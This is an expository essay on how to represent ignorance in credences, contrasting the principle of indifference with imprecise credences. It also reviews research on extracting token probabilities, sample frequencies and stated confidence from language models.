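# Representing ignorance in language models: imprecise credences and the principle of indifference

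## Credences, ignorance and the numbers a language model gives

In probability theory, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) can represent how strongly someone believes a claim. Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about how to describe the belief of someone who has no evidence either way. One tradition gives every possible answer the same probability, while another holds that no single number fits and uses a range of probabilities instead. The dispute now also concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these models about matters on which the models have little or no information, and researchers routinely extract probabilities from them.

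Suppose someone asks a language model two questions. The first is whether a coin that a laboratory has tested and found fair will land heads on its next toss. The second is whether river A is longer than river B, where A and B are obscure rivers that appear nowhere in the model's training text. The model answers "50%" to both.

The coin answer is based on knowledge that the coin has two sides and that neither comes up more often in tests. The river answer has no comparable basis. New evidence should also affect the two numbers differently. If the coin landed heads on its last three tosses, 50% is still the right figure for the next one, but the river figure should shift with the first relevant fact. Suppose the model receives a report that A crosses two countries while B stays within one, and such a report is three times as likely if A is the longer river. The probability that A is longer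 should then rise from 50% to 75%, and checking an atlas would move it to 0 or 100%.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two intermediate cases, in which a coin of unknown bias has landed heads once in two tosses or twenty times in forty. An observer who starts by treating every bias as equally likely, and then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, should expect heads next with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is one half in both cases. One more head raises that probability to 0.6 for an observer who has seen two tosses, but only to about 0.51 for one who has seen forty.

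A listener should also draw different conclusions from the two answers. Someone who hears "50%" about the coin has about as good an answer as anyone can give before the toss and could sensibly bet at even odds, but someone who hears it about the rivers should look them up. The listener can't tell from the reply which case applies. Round numbers are especially unhelpful here. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and models express doubt, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) note that speakers use round numbers when they do not know the exact value, and that a number from a machine can seem more precise than it is.

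### Credences and the rules they obey

Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence*. A person who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. (Whether a language model has credences at all is a separate dispute.) Assigning credences usually starts with a *partition*, a division of the possibilities into answers of which exactly one is true. "Heads" and "tails" form a partition for the coin, ignoring the chance that it lands on its edge. The river question allows several partitions. One is "A is longer" and "A is not longer", and another is "A is longer", "B is longer" and "they are equally long".

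Most people who work with credences accept three rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out. No credence is negative. The credences across a partition sum to 1. The credence in a broader claim equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities it covers. For example, the credence in "A is at least as long as B" is the credence in "A is longer" plus the credence in "they are equally long".

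The best-known argument for these rules is based on betting. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, which sum to 1.05. If credences fix the prices a person will pay, this person will pay 75 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if the claim is true, and 30 dollars for one worth 100 dollars if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person spends 105 dollars to receive 100 and loses 5 dollars whether or not the claim is true. A common objection is that credences alone do not fix prices, since someone who hates gambling may refuse a bet that is plainly in their favour.

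When evidence arrives, a further rule sets the credence in every possibility it excludes to zero and multiplies the remaining credences by the same factor so that they again sum to 1. The 75% in the river example comes from this rule.

The rules above don't determine which credences to start with. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 about the rivers obey all of them, and so do 0.9 and 0.1. Subjective Bayesians accept any starting point that obeys the rules. Objective Bayesians add a further requirement, usually a version of the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal credence to claims that the evidence favours equally.

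### Uncertainty about the answer and uncertainty about the probability

With the coin, we know the probability of heads and are unsure only whether it will land heads. This is *first-order uncertainty*, or uncertainty about the answer. With the rivers, there is also *second-order uncertainty*, or uncertainty about which probabilities to give the answers. For example, we may be unsure whether 0.5 is right or whether 0.3 would be better for a pair of rivers like these.

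Researchers represent the second kind in more than one way. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use a second-order distribution, which spreads probability over the candidate probabilities. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a *credal set*, a collection of candidate probability functions with no weighting among them. The choice matters because a second-order distribution can always be averaged into a single number, while a credal set gives only a lowest and a highest value.

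Machine learning research more often distinguishes *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness that no further data would remove, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge that more data could repair. This distinction seems to fit the coin and the rivers, but researchers use the terms in incompatible ways. When a model spreads its probability evenly over several answers because it lacks the relevant knowledge, *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) calls the result epistemic. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a review, describes methods that use the spread of the output probabilities to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

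Definitions of epistemic uncertainty can also conflict. Kirchhof and his co-authors imagine a learner who has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, one putting the probability of "yes" at 0 and the other at 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among the surviving hypotheses, but close to zero if it means how many survive. The river question has the same structure, since A either is longer or is not. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so even the coin's classification depends on what the analyst has decided to leave out. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty too crude for language models. The terms "first-order" and "second-order"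 avoid this dispute because they mark only what the uncertainty is about.

### Three ways to get a number from a model

The "50%" in the example is a number the model wrote out. Such a number can also come from two other sources, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts existing methods by which of these three sources they use.

The most direct measure is the *token probability*. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) gets the model's prediction for the coin by taking the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next token and rescaling them to sum to 1. Most commercial services do not expose these probabilities. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers,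 which gives a *sample frequency*, or ask the model how sure it is, which gives a *stated confidence*.

The probability a model states in its reply is easy to confuse with the probability it assigns to the reply's tokens. Asked how likely a coin is to land heads, a model might put a token probability of 0.99 on the reply "50%". The 0.99 is how likely the model is to give that reply, not how likely heads is.

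If the answer is one token long and the software samples directly from the model's probabilities, the sample frequency approaches the token probability as the number of runs grows. Often the software doesn't sample this way. *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes a model whose probabilities lean only slightly towards heads. Under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token, that model gives heads every time. If the model reasons before answering, the frequency also no longer approaches one fixed token probability, because that probability depends on the reasoning the model has just written, as *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) explains.

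The gap between sample frequency and stated confidence is larger and harder to explain away. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then an old model, to flip a coin in 200 separate calls, and got heads in 85% of them. When they asked it to sample from a 70/30 distribution over two options, it gave the more likely option in all 200 calls, yet it wrote 0.70 and 0.30 when asked to describe the distribution. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant seems to make this worse. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released every training stage, the average distance from the target distribution rose at each stage, from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports the same failure in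 Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, so greater size does not fix it.

So 85% heads is poor evidence that a model in any sense "expects" heads. The frequency also changes with details that are irrelevant to the coin. Xiao and his colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, missed the target frequency by about 25 percentage points on average when the prompt gave the probability of only one outcome. With the best wording they tried, which gave both probabilities, the average error was about half as large. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models split heads and tails almost evenly in one language but nearly always gave the same side in another.

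The order in which the rivers are named also matters. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models of 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare things by size, including the lengths of 999 rivers, and presented each pair in both orders. The models' choices often contradicted the figures they gave when asked for them directly. Order affected every model more than any other surface cue the researchers tested, including how famous each item was. These items were well known, and the models had real information about them. With two unknown rivers, a model would have less information to counter such cues, so a token probability of 0.8 for A might reflect only that A came first. Averaging over both orders removes the bias, but a model that always picks the river named first would then average exactly 50%, even though it didn't give an even answer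 in either order.

There is some reason to trust the confidence a model states. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B and found that its stated confidence draws on information about the quality of the answer that the token probabilities do not contain. So when the stated confidence differs from the token probabilities, the stated figure is not always wrong.

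But stated confidence can also be very unstable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. The three measures barely correlated, with coefficients between −0.07 and 0.25. Under that scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed 27% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for stronger ones.

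Token probabilities are no steadier. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 pairings of model and dataset, the change in text reversed whether token scores or stated confidence looked better calibrated (closer to the observed rate of correct answers).

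A model's token probabilities and its written estimates can respond to different forms of evidence. Li and his colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B either a written-out record of 64 coin tosses or a statement of how often the coin lands heads. The model's token probabilities for the next toss followed the record closely but barely changed with the statement. The estimates that this model and two others of similar size wrote out depended mainly on the statement, and the record had little effect on them. An ideal reasoner would give the same figure both ways. So "the model's probability" is not well defined unless we specify how it was measured.

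### Four descriptions of the river case

Everyone in the dispute agrees that the credence for the fair coin is one half. There are four positions on the rivers. Defenders of the principle of indifference also give "A is longer" a credence of one half, because nothing favours either river. Defenders of *imprecise credences* give it a range of probabilities, which in complete ignorance runs from 0 to 1. Others keep the single credence of one half but say it differs from the credence for the coin in its *stability*, meaning how little it would change given relevant evidence. And some hold that a person with no evidence about the rivers has no credence about them, not even a range.

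The first three positions all appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), which illustrates them with a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias. The four part company on several points:

- What learning looks like. One report can move a credence of one half to three quarters, but it is less clear what it does to a range that already covers everything, or to a missing credence.
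- Which bets are acceptable. A single number always makes at least one side of a bet acceptable, whereas a range can leave a person free to refuse both.
- Whether the choice of partition may matter. Equal shares give "A is longer" one half in a partition of two and one third in a partition of three.
- Whether "50%" and "I don't know" report the same state of mind.
- Whether any test on a language model, of its replies or its internal activity, could tell an even split from no opinion.
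- Whether anyone can score a range against the truth as fairly as a single number.

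## The case for equal credences: the principle of indifference

The philosopher Roger White defended the principle of indifference in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), when most philosophers had given it up. In his version, a person whose evidence supports *p* and *q* equally should have the same credence in each.

The principle of indifference alone does not produce a number, since credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are equal and so are 0.1 and 0.1. Getting one half for the rivers also requires the rule that credences across a partition sum to 1. Together, the two rules give each of *n* equally supported answers a credence of 1/*n*.

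Other writers use the same name for a stronger rule. According to the version in Eva's *Principles of Indifference*, someone with no relevant evidence about which of *n* answers is true should have a credence of 1/*n* in each. White's version applies only if the evidence supports the answers equally. The stronger version assumes that a lack of relevant evidence amounts to equal support, and most of the problems with the principle come from this assumption.

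In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided that the cases are equally possible, by which he meant that we are equally undecided about them. He also derived the formula (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for the coin of unknown bias. John Maynard Keynes gave the principle of indifference its present name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), but he also showed how easily it leads to contradictions and kept only a restricted version. He thought that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared at all, which makes him a forerunner of the opposing view too.

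### White's argument from evidential symmetry

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that river A is longer and 0.4 that river B is, and admits that nothing they know favours A. Either their extra confidence comes from evidence that does favour A, or they have no reason to be more confident in one claim than in the other. A detective would make the same mistake by being surer of one suspect's guilt than another's when the evidence implicates both equally.

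White's argument is a good one against subjective Bayesians, who would allow the 0.6 and 0.4. It is much weaker against someone who represents ignorance with a range, because a person whose credence runs from 0 to 1 for each river doesn't lean towards A either. The argument shows that the two attitudes should match, but not that each should be a single number.

White's second argument, based on statistical inference, would supply the number. Nearly everyone accepts that if 90% of the balls in an urn are black, and you know nothing else about the ball you draw, your credence in black should be 0.9. White applies the same rule to claims. Exactly one of "the ball is black" and "the ball is white" is true, so half of these claims are true. If you know nothing else relevant to which one is true, your credence in each should be one half.

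Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference and Against the Wide Interval View*, sides with White but rejects this step. The share of true claims in a partition depends on how we list the possibilities, whereas the share of black balls in an urn does not. Someone who knows both that 90% of the balls are black and that one of the two claims is true should have a credence of 0.9 that the drawn ball is black, so the share of black balls overrides the share of true claims. A defender of White could answer that the share of true claims may still count when it is all we have, but that share drops from one half to one third if we list three possible colours instead of two, even though the urn is the same.

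Wilcox's distinction also causes some difficulty for his own defence of the principle. Critics object that the principle derives knowledge from ignorance. He replies that ordinary statistical reasoning does the same. Staff at an eye clinic who know that 99% of a country's people have brown eyes can be confident that the next patient from there does too, even though that patient might belong to a family whose eyes are all blue. Wilcox sees no promising difference between the two cases. But the clinic's figure summarises facts about people, whereas the credence of one half in the rivers example only reflects the number of possible answers.

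### Pettigrew's argument from accuracy

Richard Pettigrew starts from the question of which credences would be closest to the truth, rather than from evidence. In *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, he calls the resulting argument the Argument from Accuracy. Pettigrew (2018) sets out its three premises in *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*.

The first premise is a measure of inaccuracy. Ideal credences would be 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. The Brier score measures how far someone's credences fall short of this ideal by adding up the squared gaps between each credence and its ideal value, so a lower score is better. The second premise is a decision rule called Maximin, under which a person picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The third is a theorem that anyone who applies Maximin to inaccuracy will choose equal credences.

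A short calculation shows this for two answers. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in each scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 whichever is true. Someone with 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B does better if A is longer, scoring 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, but scores 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if B is longer. The worst case is therefore 0.5 for the even split and 0.98 for the uneven one. Any uneven split has a worst case above 0.5, because it puts less than one half on one of the answers, and that answer might be true.

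The same holds for more answers. With *n* answers at 1/*n* each, the score is 1 − 1/*n* whichever answer is true (two thirds for three answers). Any other assignment gives some answer less than 1/*n*, and scores worse than 1 − 1/*n* if that answer is true.

The argument depends on Maximin, since the mathematics is not in dispute. Pettigrew himself calls the rule "an extreme sort of risk aversion". Someone who follows it would turn down a bet that pays £1 billion if the sun rises tomorrow and costs £1 if it doesn't, because losing £1 is worse than losing nothing. *Testing Minimax for Rational Ignorant Agents* (2017) objects that Pettigrew gives no argument for the rule and treats it as "normative bedrock".

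Pettigrew later gave up the argument. In his book manuscript *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2021), he considers a choice between two options whose results depend on something you know nothing about. The first yields 1 or slightly more, and the second yields either 1,000 or slightly less than 1. Maximin requires choosing the first, but choosing the second is surely at least permissible. He concludes that nobody is obliged to be that cautious.

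The case for the principle depends heavily on which rule replaces Maximin. One candidate, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results. Pettigrew shows that equal credences still score best for anyone who gives the best case a weight of at most 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of possible answers. With two answers, mild caution is enough, since the worst case only has to weigh at least as much as the best. With ten answers, the best case can have a weight of at most a tenth.

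The answer is different for people who are more willing to take risks. If someone puts a weight of 0.7 on the best case and 0.3 on the worst, the even split scores 0.5 in both cases, but credences of 0.7 and 0.3 score 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42, which is better. Since this person has no reason to prefer either river, they may give the 0.7 to A or to B. Pettigrew accepts that rational people with no evidence can therefore have different credences. This means the accuracy argument supports an even split only for people with a certain attitude to risk, and few defenders of the principle wanted it to depend on temperament.

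Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that the principle of indifference, as Pettigrew formulates it, makes it impossible to learn from experience. For example, ten tosses of a coin of unknown bias have 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails, and someone who is indifferent over them gives each a credence of 1/1,024. After nine heads in a row, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and one in tails, and they are still equally likely, so the credence in heads on the tenth toss is still one half. Someone who instead applied the principle to the coin's possible biases would by then have a credence of 10/11 in heads.

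### Wilcox's two urns

Wilcox tries to support the principle without any theory of accuracy or risk, using an example with two urns. Every ball in the first urn is either black or white. Each ball in the second could be any of ten colours, including black. You know nothing about the proportions, so every ball in the second urn could be orange. Someone draws one ball from each urn. Wilcox asks whether you should be less confident that the second ball is black than that the first one is.

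Wilcox thinks you should clearly be more confident of drawing a black ball from the first urn than from the second, and that you would pick the first urn if a black ball won you a million dollars. The principle of indifference explains why, since it gives black a credence of one half for the first urn and one tenth for the second. The *wide interval view*, on which a person without evidence has a credence running from 0 to 1, gives black the same range for both urns, so it supplies no reason to prefer the first.

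Wilcox generalises from this case by varying its details. Replacing the balls with cubes, or black with magenta, does not change the intuition, but changing the number of possible colours does. Anyone who gives equal credences for the balls but not for the cubes would need to explain why. Wilcox limits the resulting principle to cases with finitely many outcomes and a "uniquely correct" way of dividing them up. He thinks such cases are common enough in ordinary life. For example, a man buying flowers may know that his girlfriend's favourite colour is either purple or red, and remember nothing that favours one over the other.

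One objection is that readers of the urn case are not really ignorant. People who fill urns tend to mix the colours, and if the colours are mixed, a ball from a ten-colour urn is less likely to be black. Wilcox replies that we can stipulate that you have no such evidence. But the intuition may still come from that evidence, because someone with a lifetime's experience of mixed bags of sweets can't easily set it aside when asked to.

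A second objection is that a range might also fit the intuition. Jonas Karge, replying to Wilcox, argues that a form of imprecise credence does. The smallest change is to exclude 0 and 1 from the range and keep every value between them. Each probability function in the set can then give black a lower probability for the second urn than for the first.

Wilcox shows that this small change is not enough. Some function in the set gives "the first ball is black" a probability of 0.1. It must then give "the second ball is black" less than 0.1. That leaves more than 0.9 for the other nine colours, so at least one of them gets more than 0.1. According to that function, the second ball is more likely to be that colour than the first ball is to be black. This contradicts the intuition that *every* colour from the second urn is less likely than either colour from the first.

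Narrower ranges do satisfy it. Suppose your credence in each colour for the first urn runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and in each colour for the second from 0.05 to 0.15. Every function in the set then makes every second-urn colour less likely than either first-urn colour, even though you have no single credence in any colour. So the urn example is evidence against the widest range but not against ranges in general. A defender of narrower ranges still has to explain why the first urn's range starts at 0.4 rather than 0.3. Eva also cites a result by the philosopher Susanna Rinard that prescribing narrower ranges as a general rule for ignorance leads to incoherence.

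### The partition objection

All these arguments assume that we already know which answers to treat equally. Suppose you know nothing about the colour of a book. Indifference over the partition "red" and "not red" gives red one half. If you know that the book is red, blue or black, indifference over that partition gives red one third. Keynes pointed out that the result is worse if we apply the two-way split to each colour in turn. Red, blue and black then get one half each, so the credences of three mutually exclusive claims sum to 1.5.

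The river example has the same weakness if we change the question slightly. With no evidence about whether river A is longer than 300 kilometres, indifference between yes and no gives a probability of one half. It also gives one half for whether the river is longer than 600 kilometres. The probability that the length is above 300 and at most 600 kilometres is the first probability minus the second, which is zero, so someone who gives both answers is certain that the length is not in that range.

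Keynes's remedy was to apply the principle only to alternatives that we cannot split further into alternatives of the same kind. This works well for a prize behind one of three doors. It rules out the partition into "behind door 1" and "behind door 2 or 3", because the second alternative splits into two of the same kind as the first. It works less well for colours, because red splits into scarlet and crimson. Pettigrew gives the example of a six-year-old boy who knows only the names of the three candidates in the 2020 American presidential election. It seems that the boy should give each candidate one third. But he could also start with "Joe wins" and "Joe loses", give each one half, and then divide the second half between the other two candidates. Pettigrew no longer thinks that the finest partition the boy can conceive of determines which credences he should have.

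A continuous quantity has no finest partition to use by default. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long, and you know nothing else about them. What is the chance that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre?

| What you are indifferent over | The same claim in those terms | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a side, from 0 to 1 | length at most 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Area of a face, from 0 to 1 | area at most 1/4 | 1/4 |
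| Volume, from 0 to 1 | volume at most 1/8 | 1/8 |

The three claims in the middle column are true of exactly the same cubes, so a person who applies the principle to all three descriptions has three different credences in one claim.

Wilcox excludes cases like the cube from his principle. He thinks that in other cases we can usually recognise the right partition, much as we recognise chairs without being able to define them. Meacham, in *Impermissive Bayesianism* (2014), argues that the choice of description causes problems in every case of indifference, even the three doors. Wilcox answers that someone unaware of a rival partition can still apply the principle. This excuses the person, but it makes the right credence depend on which descriptions they happen to have thought of.

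### Jaynes: the same problem must get the same answer

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought the objection could be turned into a method. If two descriptions state the same problem, a rational person should give the same answer to both, and this requirement may be strict enough to determine the answer.

Jaynes's argument works well for the original river question. If we swap the names A and B, we face the same problem as before, because we know nothing that distinguishes the rivers. "A is longer" and "B is longer" must therefore have equal credences. The argument doesn't require equal credences across the three-way partition that includes "they are equally long", because swapping the names doesn't turn "A is longer" into "they are equally long". We also know that two rivers almost never have exactly the same length, so the credence in each of the other answers is very close to one half.

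Jaynes's best-known success was his answer to a puzzle from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The problem is to find the chance that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Three natural ways of choosing the chord give 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Jaynes noticed that the puzzle includes neither the circle's size nor its exact position, so the answer should not change if we enlarge the circle or shift it slightly. Only one way of choosing the chord meets this condition, and it gives 1/2.

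For the cubes, it is natural to require that the answer stay the same if we change the unit of length, or switch from length to area or volume. A credence spread evenly over ratios meets this requirement. It makes a side between 0.1 and 0.2 metres exactly as likely as one between 0.2 and 0.4, or between 0.4 and 0.8. If the smallest cube the factory makes has a side of 0.1 metres, the chance that the side is at most 0.5 metres is about 0.70, whether we calculate with length, area or volume.

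But the original puzzle had no smallest cube, and the method fails without one. Repeated halving divides the lengths between one half and zero into infinitely many intervals. The method gives each interval the same probability, so the probabilities cannot sum to 1. Adding a tiny minimum doesn't help much, because the answer then depends on that minimum, which we know nothing about. The answer is about 0.90 with a minimum side of a thousandth of a metre and about 0.95 with a millionth.

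The method also requires deciding which re-descriptions count. If each cube sits in a box one metre wide and the sides range from 0.1 to 0.9 metres, the gap left beside the cube has the same range. Spreading credence evenly over ratios of side lengths gives a chance of about 0.73 that the side is at most half a metre. Doing the same with ratios of gaps gives about 0.27. Someone who prefers the first answer presumably thinks the side matters more than the gap to how the factory works. That may well be right, but it is a belief about factories, not a consequence of ignorance. Jaynes's method therefore handles the rivers and Bertrand's chord, which have enough symmetry, but leaves the cubes and the colour of the book unresolved.

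### White: the symmetry judgements are at fault

White's reply is that the contradiction appears before anyone has assigned a credence. Take the cubes again, and divide the face area into four equal ranges. The objector makes two judgements about the evidence:

- It supports "the side is at most 1/2" and "the side is more than 1/2" equally.
- It supports all four ranges of area equally.

"The side is at most 1/2" is the same claim as "the area is in the lowest range", and "the side is more than 1/2" is the same claim as "the area is in one of the top three ranges". If claims can have equal support at all, then two claims with the same support as a third have the same support as each other. So the evidence supports "the area is in the second range" exactly as well as "the area is in one of the top three ranges". This is absurd, because the top three ranges include the second range and two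 others.

No step of this derivation used the principle of indifference. At least one of the two judgements must be false, and the principle applies only when such a judgement is true. White concludes that the paradoxes are no reason to reject the principle.

This is a convincing defence of the conditional principle if the judgements really are about *equal* support. Often we have established only the weaker claim that we can't tell which of two claims the evidence supports more. A small addition to the evidence shows the difference. Suppose a former worker at the factory vaguely recalls that the cubes were on the small side. If the evidence was exactly balanced before, it should now favour the smaller cubes. Many people would still be unable to say which cubes it favours, which suggests that it was never exactly balanced. Unlike equal support, being unable to tell which claim is better supported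 can hold between A and B and between B and C without holding between A and C, so White's derivation fails on this weaker reading.

White can consistently deny that the evidence is symmetrical over lengths, areas, or both, but the person looking at the cube still needs a credence. We have a separate reason to accept the symmetry between the two rivers, because swapping their names changes nothing, but we have no such reason for "Is river A longer than 300 kilometres?", and White's version of the principle doesn't determine a credence there.

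### Eva: refusing to compare

Eva replaces numerical credences with comparisons, such as being more confident in one claim than in another. This allows two versions of the principle. In the first, a person with no evidence is *equally confident* in every answer of every partition. This avoids contradictory numbers but leads to the absurdity that White derived, in which the person is equally confident that the area is in the second range and that it is in one of the top three. In Eva's example, such a person wouldn't pay even a cent to exchange a ticket that wins a million dollars on the second range for one that wins the same amount on any of the top three. The philosopher John Norton regards this pattern as a mark of true ignorance, but Eva takes it as a reason to reject the first version.

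In the second version, which Eva defends, a person with no evidence *makes no comparison* between the answers. Given any two answers, they are neither more confident in one nor equally confident in both. The absurd result no longer follows, because a refusal to compare does not carry over from one pair to the next. The person can refuse to compare short sides with long ones, or any range of area with another, and still be more confident in the top three ranges together than in the second alone.

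Eva shows by example that the requirements are consistent. The example uses four probability functions, each of which gives 0.7 to a different range of area and 0.1 to each of the other three. One claim counts as more credible than another only if all four functions give it a higher probability. No two ranges are comparable, because each is more probable than the other under one of the functions. The claim that the side is at most one half is also not comparable with its negation, since one function gives it a probability of 0.7 and the other three give it 0.1. But all four functions give the top three ranges together a higher probability than the second range alone.

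This version handles every partition at once, including those for the cube and the book, which neither Jaynes nor White could settle. Its drawback emerges when Eva adds one mild assumption: anyone at least as confident in *q* as in *p* should be at least as confident in *not-p* as in *not-q*. He proves that a person with no evidence about anything is then at least as confident in *q* as in *p* only when *p* logically entails *q*.

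To prove this, suppose someone is at least as confident in *q* as in *p*, although *p* does not entail *q*. By the added assumption, they are at least as confident in *not-p* as in *not-q*. They are also at least as confident in *not-q* as in "*p* and not *q*", because "*p* and not *q*" entails *not-q*. So they are at least as confident in *not-p* as in "*p* and not *q*". But those two claims belong to a single partition, whose third answer is "*p* and *q*", and the principle forbids comparing them.

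So a completely ignorant person can make only the comparisons that logic provides. "The first ball is black" neither entails nor follows from "the second ball is black", so under Eva's rule a person facing Wilcox's urns cannot be more confident of drawing black from the two-colour urn than from the ten-colour one. The rule doesn't give a credence of one half for the rivers either. It even forbids judging A and B equally likely to be the longer, although swapping their names seemed to give a good reason to do so.

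## The case for imprecise credences

Eva's example used four probability functions and counted one claim as more credible than another only where all four agreed. Defenders of imprecise credences apply the same device to belief in general, representing a person's beliefs with a *credal set*, a set of probability functions that each obey the ordinary rules for credences. Anna Mahtani's handbook chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* describes an account in which whatever holds for every function in the set holds for the person. If every function gives rain a higher probability than snow, the person is more confident of rain. If some functions give rain the higher probability and others give it to snow, it is indeterminate which the person thinks more likely.

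The smallest probability that any function in the set gives a claim is the claim's *lower probability*, and the largest is its *upper probability*. For the fair coin, every function gives heads 0.5, so both are 0.5. Someone with no evidence about the rivers has no reason to exclude any function, so "A is longer" has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. This widest range is called a *vacuous credence*.

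The two endpoints omit the set's information about how the probabilities of different claims are related. "A is longer" and "A is not longer" both range from 0 to 1, but any function that assigns 0.3 to the first assigns 0.7 to the second. For a coin of unknown bias, "heads on the first toss" and "heads on the first two tosses" also both range from 0 to 1, but no function assigns the second claim a higher probability than the first.

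A credal set can also respect the symmetry between the rivers without giving either of them one half. If we ignore ties, swapping the names turns a function that gives A 0.3 into one that gives A 0.7. The set already contains both functions, so it stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes beliefs that happen to be symmetrical from evidence that the thing itself is symmetrical. Laboratory tests provide such evidence for the coin, but there is none for the rivers.

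### Buying and selling prices

Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) connects these ranges to bets. For a ticket that pays 1 dollar if A is longer, the lower probability is the most a person would pay, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. Someone whose credence runs from 0.3 to 0.7 would buy at 30 cents or less, sell at 70 cents or more, and do neither at 50 cents.

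Setting a selling price for a ticket also sets a buying price for the opposite ticket. Someone who sells the ticket on A for 70 cents gains 70 cents if A is not longer and loses 30 cents if it is. Buying a ticket on "A is not longer" for 30 cents has the same results. So the upper probability of a claim is 1 minus the lower probability of its negation.

For the fair coin, the buying and selling prices are both 50 cents. For the rivers, a person with a vacuous credence would pay nothing for the ticket and would not sell it for less than a dollar. A person with a single credence has no such gap between prices, because if one side of a bet has a negative expected value, the other side has a positive one. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga argues that the freedom to refuse both sides leads to bad decisions when several bets are offered in a row.

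The prices also suggest a way to measure how little the evidence bears on a claim. Franz Huber, writing about a related theory, treats a claim's lower probability as the degree to which the evidence supports it. The measure is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of the claim and its negation. It is 0 for the coin and 1 for the rivers. For someone with single credences it is always 0, even when the evidence has no bearing on the claim.

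Jon Williamson, who defends single credences, objects that one-sided prices need not reveal belief. A person whose credence is exactly one half could also hold out for a bargain, and would then refuse the same bets as someone with a wide range. We learn more by asking for one price at which they would take either side. But the philosopher Mark Kaplan had already pointed out in 1983 that a person who names 0.8 because they have to name a number may have no reason for choosing 0.8. Both points seem right, so prices illustrate what a range means but can't show whether someone has one.

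### How much evidence there is

Suppose that the first report raised the credence in "A is longer" from one half to three quarters, and a second report favours B just as strongly. The credence falls back to where it started, at one half, although the person now has two reports instead of none. Keynes thought that in such cases "something seems to have increased", and he called it the *weight* of the evidence. The philosopher James Joyce contrasts weight with *balance*, which is how far the evidence favours one side. He argues that a single number can represent only the balance.

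A credal set can sometimes record both. Of the two coins of unknown bias from earlier, one landed heads once in two tosses and the other twenty times in forty. Suppose the set contains three probability functions, which start as if two earlier tosses had produced no heads, one head and two heads respectively. After one head in two real tosses, they give probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 that the next toss will land heads. After twenty heads in forty, the probabilities range only from about 0.48 to 0.52.

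Walley tentatively suggested using the width of the range as a measure of weight, but conflicting evidence is a problem for this proposal. If a person starts with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for the rivers and updates every function in the credal set on the two opposing reports, the range returns to 0.2 to 0.8. Like the single number, the credal set then fails to reflect the added evidence.

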